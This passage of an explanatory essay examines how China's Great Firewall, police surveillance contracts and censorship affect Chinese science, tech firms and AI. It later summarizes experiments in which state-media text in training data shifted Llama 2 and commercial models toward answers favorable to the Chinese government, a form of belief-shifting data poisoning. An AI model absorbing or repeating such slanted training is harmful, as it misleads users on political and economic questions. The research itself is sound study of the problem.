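Some researchers could still reach Google through a VPN. Hussinger and Palladini cite a 2015 survey of 371 students and staff at Tsinghua University, one of China's best, in which 26% said they could regularly use a VPN to get past the Firewall, compared with the 3–5% of urban residents who used VPNs. None of the common methods of bypassing it worked well, however, and in 2010 VPNs were less common and often unstable.

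Hussinger and Palladini expected elite universities in two national excellence programs to have better access, perhaps with official approval, but economists there seem to have lost about as much as those elsewhere. Sun found that the clearest exemptions went to institutions with foreign backers who could insist on them. People at New York University's Shanghai campus can generally open sites that China blocks elsewhere. At Tsinghua, members of a college founded by the American financier Stephen Schwarzman get a built-in VPN that other students don't. These arrangements cover too few people to protect Chinese research as a whole.

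A block can also lead people to evade the Firewall. PoliSciData's *Censorship Block on Instagram Spurred VPN Use Among Millions of Chinese Users* summarizes research on China's 2014 ban on Instagram. Millions of people got VPNs to keep using the app, and could then open sites the government had blocked years earlier. If many scientists were among them, the harm from lost access should have shrunk.

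More recent evidence on scientists is mixed. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) compared the use of ChatGPT in research papers from countries with and without legal access to it. In a sample of 15,299 papers, use was 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without access. In a more restricted sample of 2,220, use was 2.1 points lower in those countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

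In 2017 a researcher warned in the *South China Morning Post* that losing VPNs could drive skilled people abroad. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) reports that a crackdown in recent years has made VPNs harder for ordinary users to get. Scientists with technical skills or helpful employers may have noticed little difference, but students who can't get a VPN may never learn which foreign tools they are missing.

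### Is Google a fair test of censorship?

The studies use different dates for the start of the loss. Hussinger and Palladini chose 2010 because Google's search engine, then the main way to find scientific information, became very difficult to use. Zheng and Wang chose 2014 because all of Google's services stopped working then. Both dates are defensible, but each raises doubts about the other study's results. If Chinese inventors had already lost most of their access in 2010, the period before June 2014 was not normal, and Zheng and Wang's estimate leaves out the earlier damage. If Google was still fairly easy to reach until 2014, it is strange that economists lost more than a quarter of their output in the first years after 2010.

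Kong and colleagues' version with 2012 as the dividing year gives some reassurance that their result doesn't depend on one date. But it can't show that blocking Google caused the decline, because a gradual decline with some other cause would also make the years after 2012 look worse than the years before.

The comparison also starts from a censored search engine, because until 2010 Google removed results that the Chinese government didn't want people to see. The studies therefore measure what research lost when a censored Google, rather than a free internet, was almost entirely blocked. They leave out whatever Chinese science was already losing before 2010, including any harm from fear, which can occur even when websites aren't blocked.

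Much of the measured harm was avoidable. According to a research summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, Chinese regulators considered Google Scholar, the company's search engine for academic papers, a legal service. The Firewall blocked it only because it was on the google.com domain. The government could have let Google Scholar through and still suppressed political news. Sun reports that the broadest blocking has eased since 2017, as the authorities have learned to block the sensitive parts of a site and leave the rest open. China could therefore keep its political censorship and suffer less from it than it did in 2014.

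Whether the harm lasts is also uncertain. Kong and colleagues describe an effect on firms that stayed large. Among economists, the drop came immediately and then faded, which looks more like a one-off disruption than permanently slower growth. Researchers may have learned to use other tools, or Chinese search engines may have improved. A faded effect on one group of economists doesn't rule out a lasting effect on the kinds of ideas people pursue, but it is a reason not to project the early losses decades ahead.

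### Losses inside a growing total

Chinese science grew enormously during these years. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) shows that China publishes more research than any other country and has passed the United Kingdom to take second place in the leading journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor.

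This growth is compatible with large losses. Suppose that a country's research output grows by 8% a year and a block permanently removes 10% of it. The country gets back to its earlier level after

ln(1/0.9) / ln(1.08) ≈ 1.4 years.

A loss of 28% would take a little over four years to make up. In either case, the dip might be hard to notice on a chart covering two decades.

Deng and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the idea that the Firewall is steadily isolating Chinese science. They analyzed about 45 million papers published between 1980 and 2025. Chinese authors cite Chinese work more than they used to, but there is also far more Chinese work to cite. To allow for this, they shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references and their dates. They then divided the actual share of domestic references by the share in the shuffled data. For China this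 ratio has stayed above 1, so Chinese authors still favor domestic work, but it has fallen for about 15 years.

Some of that fall may be due to arithmetic. Suppose Chinese authors are four times as likely to cite a given Chinese paper as a comparable foreign one. If Chinese papers are 5% of the total, about 17% of references will be domestic, and the ratio will be 3.5. If Chinese papers grow to 25%, 57% of references will be domestic and the ratio will fall to 2.3, although nobody's preferences have changed. Still, the ratio would probably have risen if the loss of Google had cut most Chinese scientists off from foreign work.

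Deng and colleagues also found that Chinese papers are getting closer to American ones in how often they displace the earlier work they cite, a sign of originality. Censorship has not confined Chinese science to copying. But the figures don't show whether Chinese science would have caught up sooner with an open internet, because they include no comparison group that kept its access.

None of the studies based on Google's removal follows its effects beyond 2020, and later data will be harder to interpret because American policy has changed too. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon et al., 2024) found that scientists in China have cited American research less as US-China tensions have grown, though their productivity has not fallen. In March 2026, the organizers of NeurIPS announced that they would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions. If Chinese researchers lose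 touch with foreign colleagues in the next few years, the Great Firewall will be only one possible cause.

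## State contracts, surveillance data and protected markets

The wave of blocking that reduced citations of Chinese scientists' work also raised the revenue of Chinese data-intensive companies. Political control can therefore help some businesses while harming research. Police forces buy AI to monitor the population, which gives the sellers money and data, and the Great Firewall keeps out foreign competitors. Economists have studied the police contracts in more detail, but these involve surveillance rather than censorship.

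### From protests to police contracts

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. It studies facial recognition in China, which the police want for political control. If the two do strengthen each other, protests should lead the police to buy more of the technology, the purchases should reduce later protests, and the companies that sell it should develop more products.

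They measured unrest with GDELT, a database whose software extracts events from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 episodes in China from 2014 to 2020, including demonstrations, public demands and threats to boycott. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They compared unrest and purchases in each quarter for each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province.

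Although censorship can hide protests, Beraja and colleagues think it did little to distort these figures, because Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone and other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, show similar numbers.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police forces hired fewer people and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs, which suggests they were using the software.

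Timing can't rule out a common cause, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for police technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest caused by the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home while others protest elsewhere, and it has no obvious connection to a police force's technology budget. They gave a statistical program 18 weather measurements and a record of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, and it selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest.

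The unrest predicted this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, more than in the original comparison. Weather can affect purchases by changing local incomes, but adjusting for incomes and government revenue did not change the result. Weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases. Both checks make it more likely that unrest caused the purchases.

### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

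The police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead examined what happened when the weather favored unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-unit increase in their index of such weather raised unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of police AI lowered that effect by 0.227, or

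0.227 / 0.918 ≈ 25%.

Police forces that had bought both AI and cameras reduced the effect by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, so the reduction probably isn't due to well-run local governments buying more technology in general.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. Only the weather was random, so places whose police owned more AI may also have been stricter in other ways. The result also narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the analysis.

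The police buy more after unrest, so if their purchases do make a prefecture quieter, they also remove one of the reasons to buy more. For the cycle to continue, the government must keep spending even when there is little unrest.

### More software for police and for shops

Chinese companies must register new software with the government. Beraja and colleagues collected these records for 7,837 facial-recognition firms and trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer. They counted a contract as politically motivated if it came from a public security agency in a prefecture that had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They compared how much software each firm produced before and after its first such contract.

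Within two years, a firm with one of these contracts had produced about 10.7 more programs than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of the additional programs were for commercial customers, and the rest were for the government or had no clear customer.

Firms that win police contracts after recent unrest may simply have better political connections. To check this, Beraja and colleagues compared them with firms whose first government contract came from another kind of agency, such as a public bank or hospital, in a place with similar recent unrest.

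| Extra programs after two years | Compared with firms that won no contract | Compared with firms that had non-police contracts | Compared with firms that had non-police contracts, adjusted for firm and contract size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.7 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| For government | 3.5 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| For commercial customers | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

None of the numbers in the last column is statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues object that adjusting for the contract's value removes part of the effect they want to measure, because money is one way a contract helps a firm. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, the adjusted commercial gain was 1.6 programs, which was statistically significant. Police contracts therefore probably led to more commercial software, but the gain specifically from working for the police may be closer to two programs than five.

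The contracts also made firms 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that the firms had reached the technological frontier. However, many of the export deals in their data came from a list of AI surveillance systems bought by foreign governments. A government may choose a supplier because it is cheap or politically convenient, so exports don't prove the technology was the best available.

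A contract might help one firm by drawing engineers and customers away from others. Beraja and colleagues found no sign of this among firms that never won a contract. In places with unrest, those firms produced about 24 more programs over two years, more than twice the gain for firms that won contracts. That increase seems too large to be an indirect benefit of other firms' contracts, so something else about those places probably raised output.

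### Separating the data from the contract

A police contract brings a firm money, prestige and contacts as well as data. To estimate how much the data mattered, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared two groups of firms. The first group got their first police contract from a prefecture with many surveillance cameras per person, and the second from a prefecture with few. Both groups worked for the police, but the first probably got access to much more video of faces.

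Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts produced 1.9 more commercial programs than firms with data-poor ones, which was equal to 20% of their earlier commercial output. They also produced 2.9 more programs for the government. Firms with data-poor contracts increased their commercial output too, by about 5.8 programs, so the total increase after a data-rich contract was about 7.7. The share due to the additional data was roughly

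1.9 / 7.7 ≈ 25%.

The other three-quarters came with any police contract. Some of that may also be due to data, since even a police force with few cameras has some video to share.

The additional government work could have reduced commercial output. Beraja and colleagues describe commercial software with a formula that we can simplify to

q = F(g, p, s, n),

where q is the amount of commercial software, g is government data, p is private data, s is anything the firm can use for both kinds of customer, such as tools for managing data, and n is the staff and equipment available for commercial work. More government data raises q directly and may also improve s. But the firm has to assign some of its engineers to the police project, which lowers n. The increase in commercial software shows that the benefits outweighed this loss.

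The data help with both kinds of work because a trained algorithm is easy to reuse. A program that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can also follow a shopper around a store. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang called this "algorithm spillover" and speculated that it explained why firms didn't have to choose between their two kinds of customer. One police department in Heilongjiang, a province in northeastern China, ordered a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images, far more than most companies could collect themselves.

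Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had already produced more software, so they might have pulled ahead anyway. But the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, and the result held after adjustments for the firms' age, funding and earlier output. It also held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be especially valuable, and when they left out contracts from a firm's home province. The economist Matilde Bombardini, who discussed the work at a 2021 conference, praised the data collection and said the work and its companion study were the first to show that government purchases of AI have important benefits for commercial AI (Bombardini 2021, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*).

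This is much better evidence for the value of data than Kai-Fu Lee's counts of takeout orders, because it links a particular kind of data to particular products. But Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected firms could discourage new competitors and slow the growth of the whole industry.

### Facial recognition and the rest of AI

Neither study measured censorship, and a government can film its streets and share the video with companies without it. Censorship might still help indirectly by preventing a public campaign against the cameras. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019 after such a campaign. But democracies have other ways to turn public spending and data into innovation. *AI-tocracy* gives the example of DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* suggests that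 government health records could help medical AI as police video helped facial recognition.

The results also don't extend easily to language models, because surveillance produces mostly video and very little text. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund, not a police supplier. The state's control of information is more likely to handicap language models, because censorship removes text they could be trained on.

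Even within facial recognition, the studies can't show that autocracy put China ahead of other countries, because they compare Chinese firms with each other. Beraja and colleagues cite a US government accuracy test in which Chinese companies took the top four places. This fits their theory, but China also has many engineers and generous subsidies, and half of the top ten companies came from countries other than China and Russia. They also say most of the new programs were small inventions, and that repression is not the main source of Chinese innovation in AI. They could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition took talent and money from other kinds of AI. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) had warned, in the abstract of an earlier version of the data study, that demand from surveillance states could distort innovation in this way even while promoting growth.

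### The companies since 2022

The data on contracts end in 2019, and several of the leading companies have struggled since then. SenseTime, one of the largest, earned nearly half of its 2021 revenue from its Smart City division, which sold camera-analysis systems to local governments. The division's revenue roughly halved in 2022, and SenseTime lost money every year from 2022 to 2024. By 2024 most of its revenue came from generative AI.

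Its rival Megvii was the first facial-recognition company to apply for a stock market listing. It let its Hong Kong application lapse and withdrew another in Shanghai in 2024. CloudWalk listed in Shanghai in 2022 but continued to lose money. Hikvision, a much larger company that makes surveillance cameras, stayed profitable.

Their troubles suggest that government demand was not a dependable basis for growth. Chinese local governments had less to spend after the property market slumped, and the pandemic delayed projects. These troubles don't disprove the findings about software, since a company can write many programs without making a profit.

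American sanctions hurt the companies too. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, among others, because of their role in the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. These firms had gained data by serving the police but lost access to some American technology because of it. *AI-tocracy* leaves out this loss because it compares firms in China with one another, and sanctions on the whole industry would affect both groups.

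SenseTime used some of the skills and equipment it had built up when it moved into generative AI. Police contracts may therefore have helped Chinese AI more than one would guess from the companies' later losses, but nobody has measured how much.

### Did the Firewall create China's internet giants?

Unlike police contracts, the Great Firewall is a direct form of censorship, so any benefit from it is easier to attribute to censorship. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all grew large while China was blocking American internet companies, but protection seems to have helped some of them more than others.

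Baidu benefited most clearly, because it gained many of Google's users after Google left. Alibaba depended much less on blocking. Its shopping site Taobao opened in 2003 and had beaten eBay in China by the end of 2006, although eBay was free to compete. Amazon also ran a Chinese store until 2019 but never became a leading competitor.

Tencent was only partly protected from foreign competition. China blocked Facebook in 2009, before Tencent launched the messaging app WeChat in 2011, so WeChat never had to compete with Facebook for ordinary Chinese users. But WhatsApp worked in China until 2017, and by then WeChat had more than 900 million users. These histories support Batson's view that the companies succeeded largely through their own ideas, though Baidu fits it less well.

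Ruiqi Sun (2024; not the Sun who studied citations and website blocking) tried to measure the effect of protection across the whole mobile app market in *Blocking the Giants*. Sun began with India, which banned 59 Chinese apps in June 2020 after a border clash. The apps most similar to the banned ones gained many users, while the least similar gained almost none. A ban therefore protects close substitutes rather than a country's technology industry in general.

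Sun then divided apps into about 300 narrow categories and compared those in which China had banned a major foreign app with the others. The categories with bans had about 11 more Chinese apps, and Chinese apps' market share was about 14 percentage points higher. These differences are large, but Sun had no comparable data from before the bans. China mostly blocked very popular apps, and popular kinds of apps attract more developers everywhere, so some of those Chinese apps would probably have existed without the Firewall.

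To check the effect on foreign companies, Sun compared banned apps with similar apps from the same country that China had not banned. The banned apps lost about 11 percentage points more market share in mainland China relative to their home markets. The two groups did not differ significantly in Hong Kong, where the Firewall doesn't apply. This is good evidence that the Firewall hurt the companies it blocked. Project DISCO, a site run by an American technology trade group, reports a US government estimate that the Firewall cost American social media and video companies between hundreds of millions and tens of billions of dollars. That range is too wide to be of much use, and the money American companies lost did not necessarily fund research in China.

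### Profits, users and new ideas

Protection can make a country richer and its technology worse at the same time. In the 2024 version of the study, Ruiqi Sun used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen without the Firewall. The Firewall raised Chinese real incomes by 1.05% because profits went to Chinese companies, but it lowered people's enjoyment of apps by 29% because they had to use inferior ones. The model gives income a weight of 75% and enjoyment 25%, so overall welfare was

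1.0105^0.75 × 0.71^0.25 ≈ 0.925

of what it would have been without the Firewall, a loss of about 7.5%.

A later version, *Blocking the Giants* (Ruiqi Sun, 2026), reversed the result. It estimated that removing the Firewall would lower Chinese welfare by 0.146%, because profits would move from companies like Tencent to companies like Meta. In both versions, the Firewall gives Chinese users worse apps and Chinese companies more profit, but which of these matters more evidently depends heavily on the details of the model.

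Neither welfare figure measures technological progress. The 2024 version comes closer by estimating that the Firewall made Chinese apps 4.7% less different from one another. Sun uses variety as a measure of innovation and attributes the decline to weaker competition. This supports Batson's argument that companies with a captive market have less reason to improve, although the estimate comes from the same kind of model as the welfare figures. This measure also leaves out improvements that make an existing kind of app faster or more reliable.

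Trade agreements limit a government's freedom to favor domestic companies openly, which makes it harder to replace the Firewall with tariffs or licensing. But they also contain exceptions for public morals and national security. Tomasz Bieliński, in an article on Chinese internet policy, argues that China uses these exceptions to get around its commitments and support its own firms. ITIF's *Testimony to the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Trade Regarding Censorship* (2020) also calls them disguised trade barriers. Censorship may therefore have given China protection that would have been difficult to defend as ordinary industrial policy. But India banned Chinese apps on security grounds without building anything like the Great Firewall, so a government can get some of the same protection while restricting much less speech.

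### Strong companies in open markets

Some open economies have produced successful internet companies without blocking American ones. In South Korea, Naver has long been a leading search engine even though Google is available, and most people use KakaoTalk for messages. The South Korean government gave Naver some help by refusing for years to let Google export detailed map data. Japan's most popular messaging app is LINE, which a Japanese subsidiary of Naver launched in 2011. Spotify, from Sweden, became a world leader in music streaming while competing with Apple, Google and Amazon.

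Naver and KakaoTalk succeeded because they knew their local language and customers well, which is a kind of natural protection. Spotify succeeded because it had a small home market and had to expand abroad early. Chinese companies could have taken either route too.

Ruiqi Sun's list of the 40 apps on which people worldwide spent the most time in 2021 gives a rough idea of how common such successes are. The United States had 19. China had 13, excluding Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging app listed as Chinese. Japan had two, and South Korea, Sweden and Canada had one each. Spotify was the only app from the European Union, which has about 450 million people and no firewall. Europe's record suggests that protection may have helped China keep more of its internet industry, although Europe also has many languages and separate national markets.

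TikTok is China's strongest app on the list, second to YouTube. Its parent company, ByteDance, built its recommendation technology in a protected Chinese market but faced strong domestic rivals there. TikTok then won users in countries where YouTube and Instagram were freely available. Protection may have given ByteDance time to develop, but it can't explain why people abroad chose TikTok over American apps.

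## Experiments on censored and propagandistic training data

TikTok's software learns mostly from which videos people watch, which few people bother to hide. But fear of the police keeps many political opinions out of Chinese posts. The Journal of Democracy's case for an autocratic advantage in AI, drawn from the essay by Yang and Roberts, is that autocracies gain useful data from democracies and give them distorted data in return. Experiments on both parts of this claim show that data from open countries help censors and that Chinese propaganda reaches American language models, but they give no sign that either effect improves a censoring state's technology more generally.

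### Teaching software to censor

Yang tested the first part with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. According to Farrell, Yang scored the posts for political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, which helped approximate working censors' methods.

Yang then compared the AI's accuracy under different levels of earlier censorship and repression. The AI became less accurate as earlier repression increased, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Repression leaves it fewer forbidden posts to learn from, because some people stop writing about politics. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how others switch to puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the banned ones, then invent new ones as the censors catch up. In a survey of Chinese social media users, *How We Express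 Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% of 523 respondents said they censored themselves at least a little.

Accuracy fell further during crises, when people said more of what they really thought. To see why, suppose that in quiet times one post in 1,000 complains about a local official and one in 10 million openly calls for a protest. A sample of 10 million posts then contains about 10,000 complaints but only one call to protest, so the software learns to detect complaints. When thousands of people call for protests in a crisis, it has almost nothing to compare their posts with.

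In Yang's simulations, adding more censored posts barely improved the software, and the same example explains why. Ten times as many posts would contain 100,000 complaints, which the software can already recognize, and still only about ten calls to protest. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter made the software significantly more accurate, because people there openly wrote what Weibo users avoided. Farrell points out that these posts are an imperfect substitute, since conversations outside China differ from the ones people inside China would have if they could speak freely.

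The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a small drop in accuracy would matter little to a censor with plenty of human reviewers. Inaccurate software can also be useful. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, studied an automated system and found a notable gap between its decisions and human censors' decisions, which fits Yang's result. But they concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which supports other methods of control.

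Language models may also be better censors than older software. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of instructions for training a language model to find sensitive content. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the site that such a model would censor much more efficiently and precisely than keyword filters and manual review. A model pre-trained partly on text from open countries would have learned what open criticism looks like before anyone taught it to censor. If so, language models could reduce the problem that Yang found.

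### Choosing which mistakes to make

Censors who use AI face the same choice between false alarms and misses as police do with surveillance software. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Detection software usually gives each post a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the platform acts.

An imaginary platform receives 10 million posts a day, 1,000 of which break the censors' rules. At the low threshold, its software flags 95% of the forbidden posts and 2% of the harmless ones. At the high threshold, it flags 60% of the forbidden posts and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

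| Posts per day | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged (false alarms) | 199,980 | 9,999 |
| Forbidden posts flagged | 950 | 600 |
| Forbidden posts missed | 50 | 400 |
| Share of flagged posts that are forbidden | 0.5% | 5.7% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches another 350 forbidden posts but adds about 190,000 false alarms. The platform can have people check every flagged post before deleting it. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that this creates a bottleneck and gives up much of the speed that made AI attractive. But if a reviewer can check 1,000 posts a day, the low threshold requires only about 200 reviewers, which a large Chinese platform can afford. The dilemma is therefore milder for a censor than for a police force searching for unknown dissidents, because the police may have to question an innocent person to check a false alarm.

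Yang's findings suggest that the dilemma gets worse in a crisis. Suppose a protest raises the number of forbidden posts to 100,000 a day. If the software still caught 95% at the low threshold, it would miss 5,000. If unfamiliar language lowered its success rate to 80%, it would miss 20,000. The platform could catch some of those by lowering the threshold again, but it would then delete more harmless posts at a time when people are already angry. Some protest also contains no words to detect, such as the blank sheets of paper people held up during the 2022 demonstrations against COVID-19 restrictions.

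Better software can greatly reduce both kinds of mistake, though Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can only shift the balance between them. They are right that someone will always have to choose a threshold. But if the imaginary platform's software improved enough to flag 95% of forbidden posts and only 0.1% of harmless ones, it would miss 50 posts a day and raise fewer than 10,000 false alarms. On each kind of mistake, it would do as well as the better of the two thresholds.

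Their point that people adapt to the software is more convincing. Roberts likewise called online censorship a game of cat and mouse in an interview with Truex in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*. The local officials who hide bad news from Beijing may also exaggerate threats when Beijing wants them to be vigilant, and companies that sell the software may overstate its reliability.

Regulation of recommendation algorithms adds work for technology companies. Since March 2022, major Chinese platforms whose algorithms can affect public opinion have had to file details and self-assessments with the internet regulator. They must update the filings when the algorithms change. Major updates can trigger a security review, so even a purely commercial improvement may have to wait for officials.

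### State media in Western training data

The second part of the claim is that developers in open countries absorb distorted data. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, tested an early form of this idea with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. They compared embeddings from Baidu Baike, the Chinese online encyclopedia, with embeddings from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two sets associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. Developers often used ready-made embeddings as a starting point for other software, so the differences could spread to that software.

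Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a free dataset of web pages for training language models, for text that the Chinese government had written or selected. They compared its pages with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 Chinese articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles that one text had probably copied the other, or both had copied the same source.

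About 3.1 million of the nearly 190 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX matched, or 1.64%. The share was close to this average for pages about soccer or the weather. For pages that mentioned political leaders, institutions or the economy, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who left out official websites would still collect most of this text.

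Waight and colleagues note that the matching pages outnumber those from the Chinese-language Wikipedia site by about 41 to one. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, state text still had 12 times as many matches. The 3.1 million figure is probably too low a measure of state influence, since the two collections contain only a small part of what the Chinese government writes or shapes.

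Companies rarely disclose what they train their commercial models on, so the researchers looked for traces of state text in the models' output. They chose 1,000 phrases, each 20 words long, that were especially typical of state text. They gave the first ten words of each to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and checked whether the models reproduced the rest almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

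The results are good evidence that the models learned from state text. Official language is repetitive, so a model might guess the ending of a slogan it had never seen. But the researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, which makes guessing an unlikely explanation. The results don't mean that 3% to 10% of the training data came from the Chinese government, because the researchers picked phrases that a model would be likely to memorize.

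### Retraining Llama 2

To test whether state text in the training data affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave additional pre-training to Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese text, so it was unlikely to have absorbed much Chinese propaganda already.

The researchers gave three versions of a language model additional pre-training on up to 64,000 documents each. The first was trained on scripted news, the second on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and the third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. All three then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were more favorable to the Chinese government than those of a version without the additional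 pre-training.

After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained version's answer was the more favorable one almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the additional text had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. Answers from the original version and the version retrained on ordinary web pages described China as autocratic, while the answer after retraining on 64,000 scripted articles described it as democratic.

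The second group of articles makes this result more convincing because it came from the same controlled press and covered similar events. The difference between the two groups is therefore probably due to how the government worded its scripts. But the 80% success rate measures only how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much.

The propaganda in Llama 2's training was also much more concentrated than it would be in a commercial model's. The scripted articles came one after another at the end of pre-training, when new text tends to have the most influence, whereas in commercial training they are scattered among a vast number of other documents. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge that they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training.

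### The same question in two languages

The additional training affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and had a smaller effect on Korean. This gave the researchers a way to test commercial models that they couldn't retrain. If state text had influenced those models, they should answer the same question about China more favorably when asked in Chinese than in English.

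Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each one came from. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

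Larger models did not have less of this problem. In a similar test, an AI judge rated the answer to the Chinese question more favorable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. *Model Audit*, a replication by the same team, found the same pattern in all nine newer models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The language gap alone doesn't prove that state control is responsible, because people may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, even with a free press. Waight and colleagues therefore studied 37 other countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, asking models about each country in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language tended to be kinder to its government than the English answer. In the countries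 with the freest press, there was little difference, or the English answer was kinder. Ordinary patriotism would not explain this pattern well, although countries without a free press also differ from the others in wealth and education.

### Political slant and technical ability

These experiments give little support to the idea that autocracies have an overall advantage in AI. In Yang's experiment, foreign data only helped repair a weakness that censorship had caused, and this depended on Chinese speakers elsewhere being free to write what people in China can't.

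The damage to models from open countries is real but mostly political, and it appears mainly in certain languages. A model can give a flattering account of China's political system and still write excellent software. Waight and colleagues measured how favorable the answers were but did not test whether state text made the models worse at mathematics, programming or science. Political bias may affect practical work when the subject is the economy, because pages about it matched state text at least twice as often as the average page. A model trained on official optimism could mislead someone deciding where to build a factory.

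Models built in China also show this slant. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer more favorable to China for 99% of the prompts, in English as well as in Chinese. Some of that difference may come from post-training under Chinese rules, which also teaches models to refuse certain questions.

The Llama 2 experiment also tested only the effect of adding state text, which resembles what Roberts calls flooding, and not the effect of removing text. Measuring the effect of removal would require training two models from scratch, one on a full set of text and the other on the same text without what censors had deleted. Waight and colleagues considered training many models from scratch too expensive. Since most of the deleted text would be political, the model trained on the censored text might be just as good at engineering. It could still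 do worse on questions about public health or industrial accidents, where censors remove technical facts that embarrass officials.

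## Tests of language models built under censorship rules

Chinese companies have built hundreds of AI services under censorship rules, and researchers can test what the models behind them refuse, what they get wrong and what they do well.

### What developers must do

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, before launching a service that could shape public opinion or help people mobilize, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet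 regulator.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, explains how a company can show that it complies. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped to draft it. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, eight of them under core socialist values. Even those eight include terrorism and pornography, which developers everywhere try to keep out of their models. The others cover discrimination, business violations, personal rights and reliability. Censorship therefore accounts for only part of the burden of compliance.

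Each company has to build its own test questions and a library of sensitive keywords.

| What the company builds | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | The model refuses at most 5% |
| Keyword library | 10,000, with weekly updates | None |

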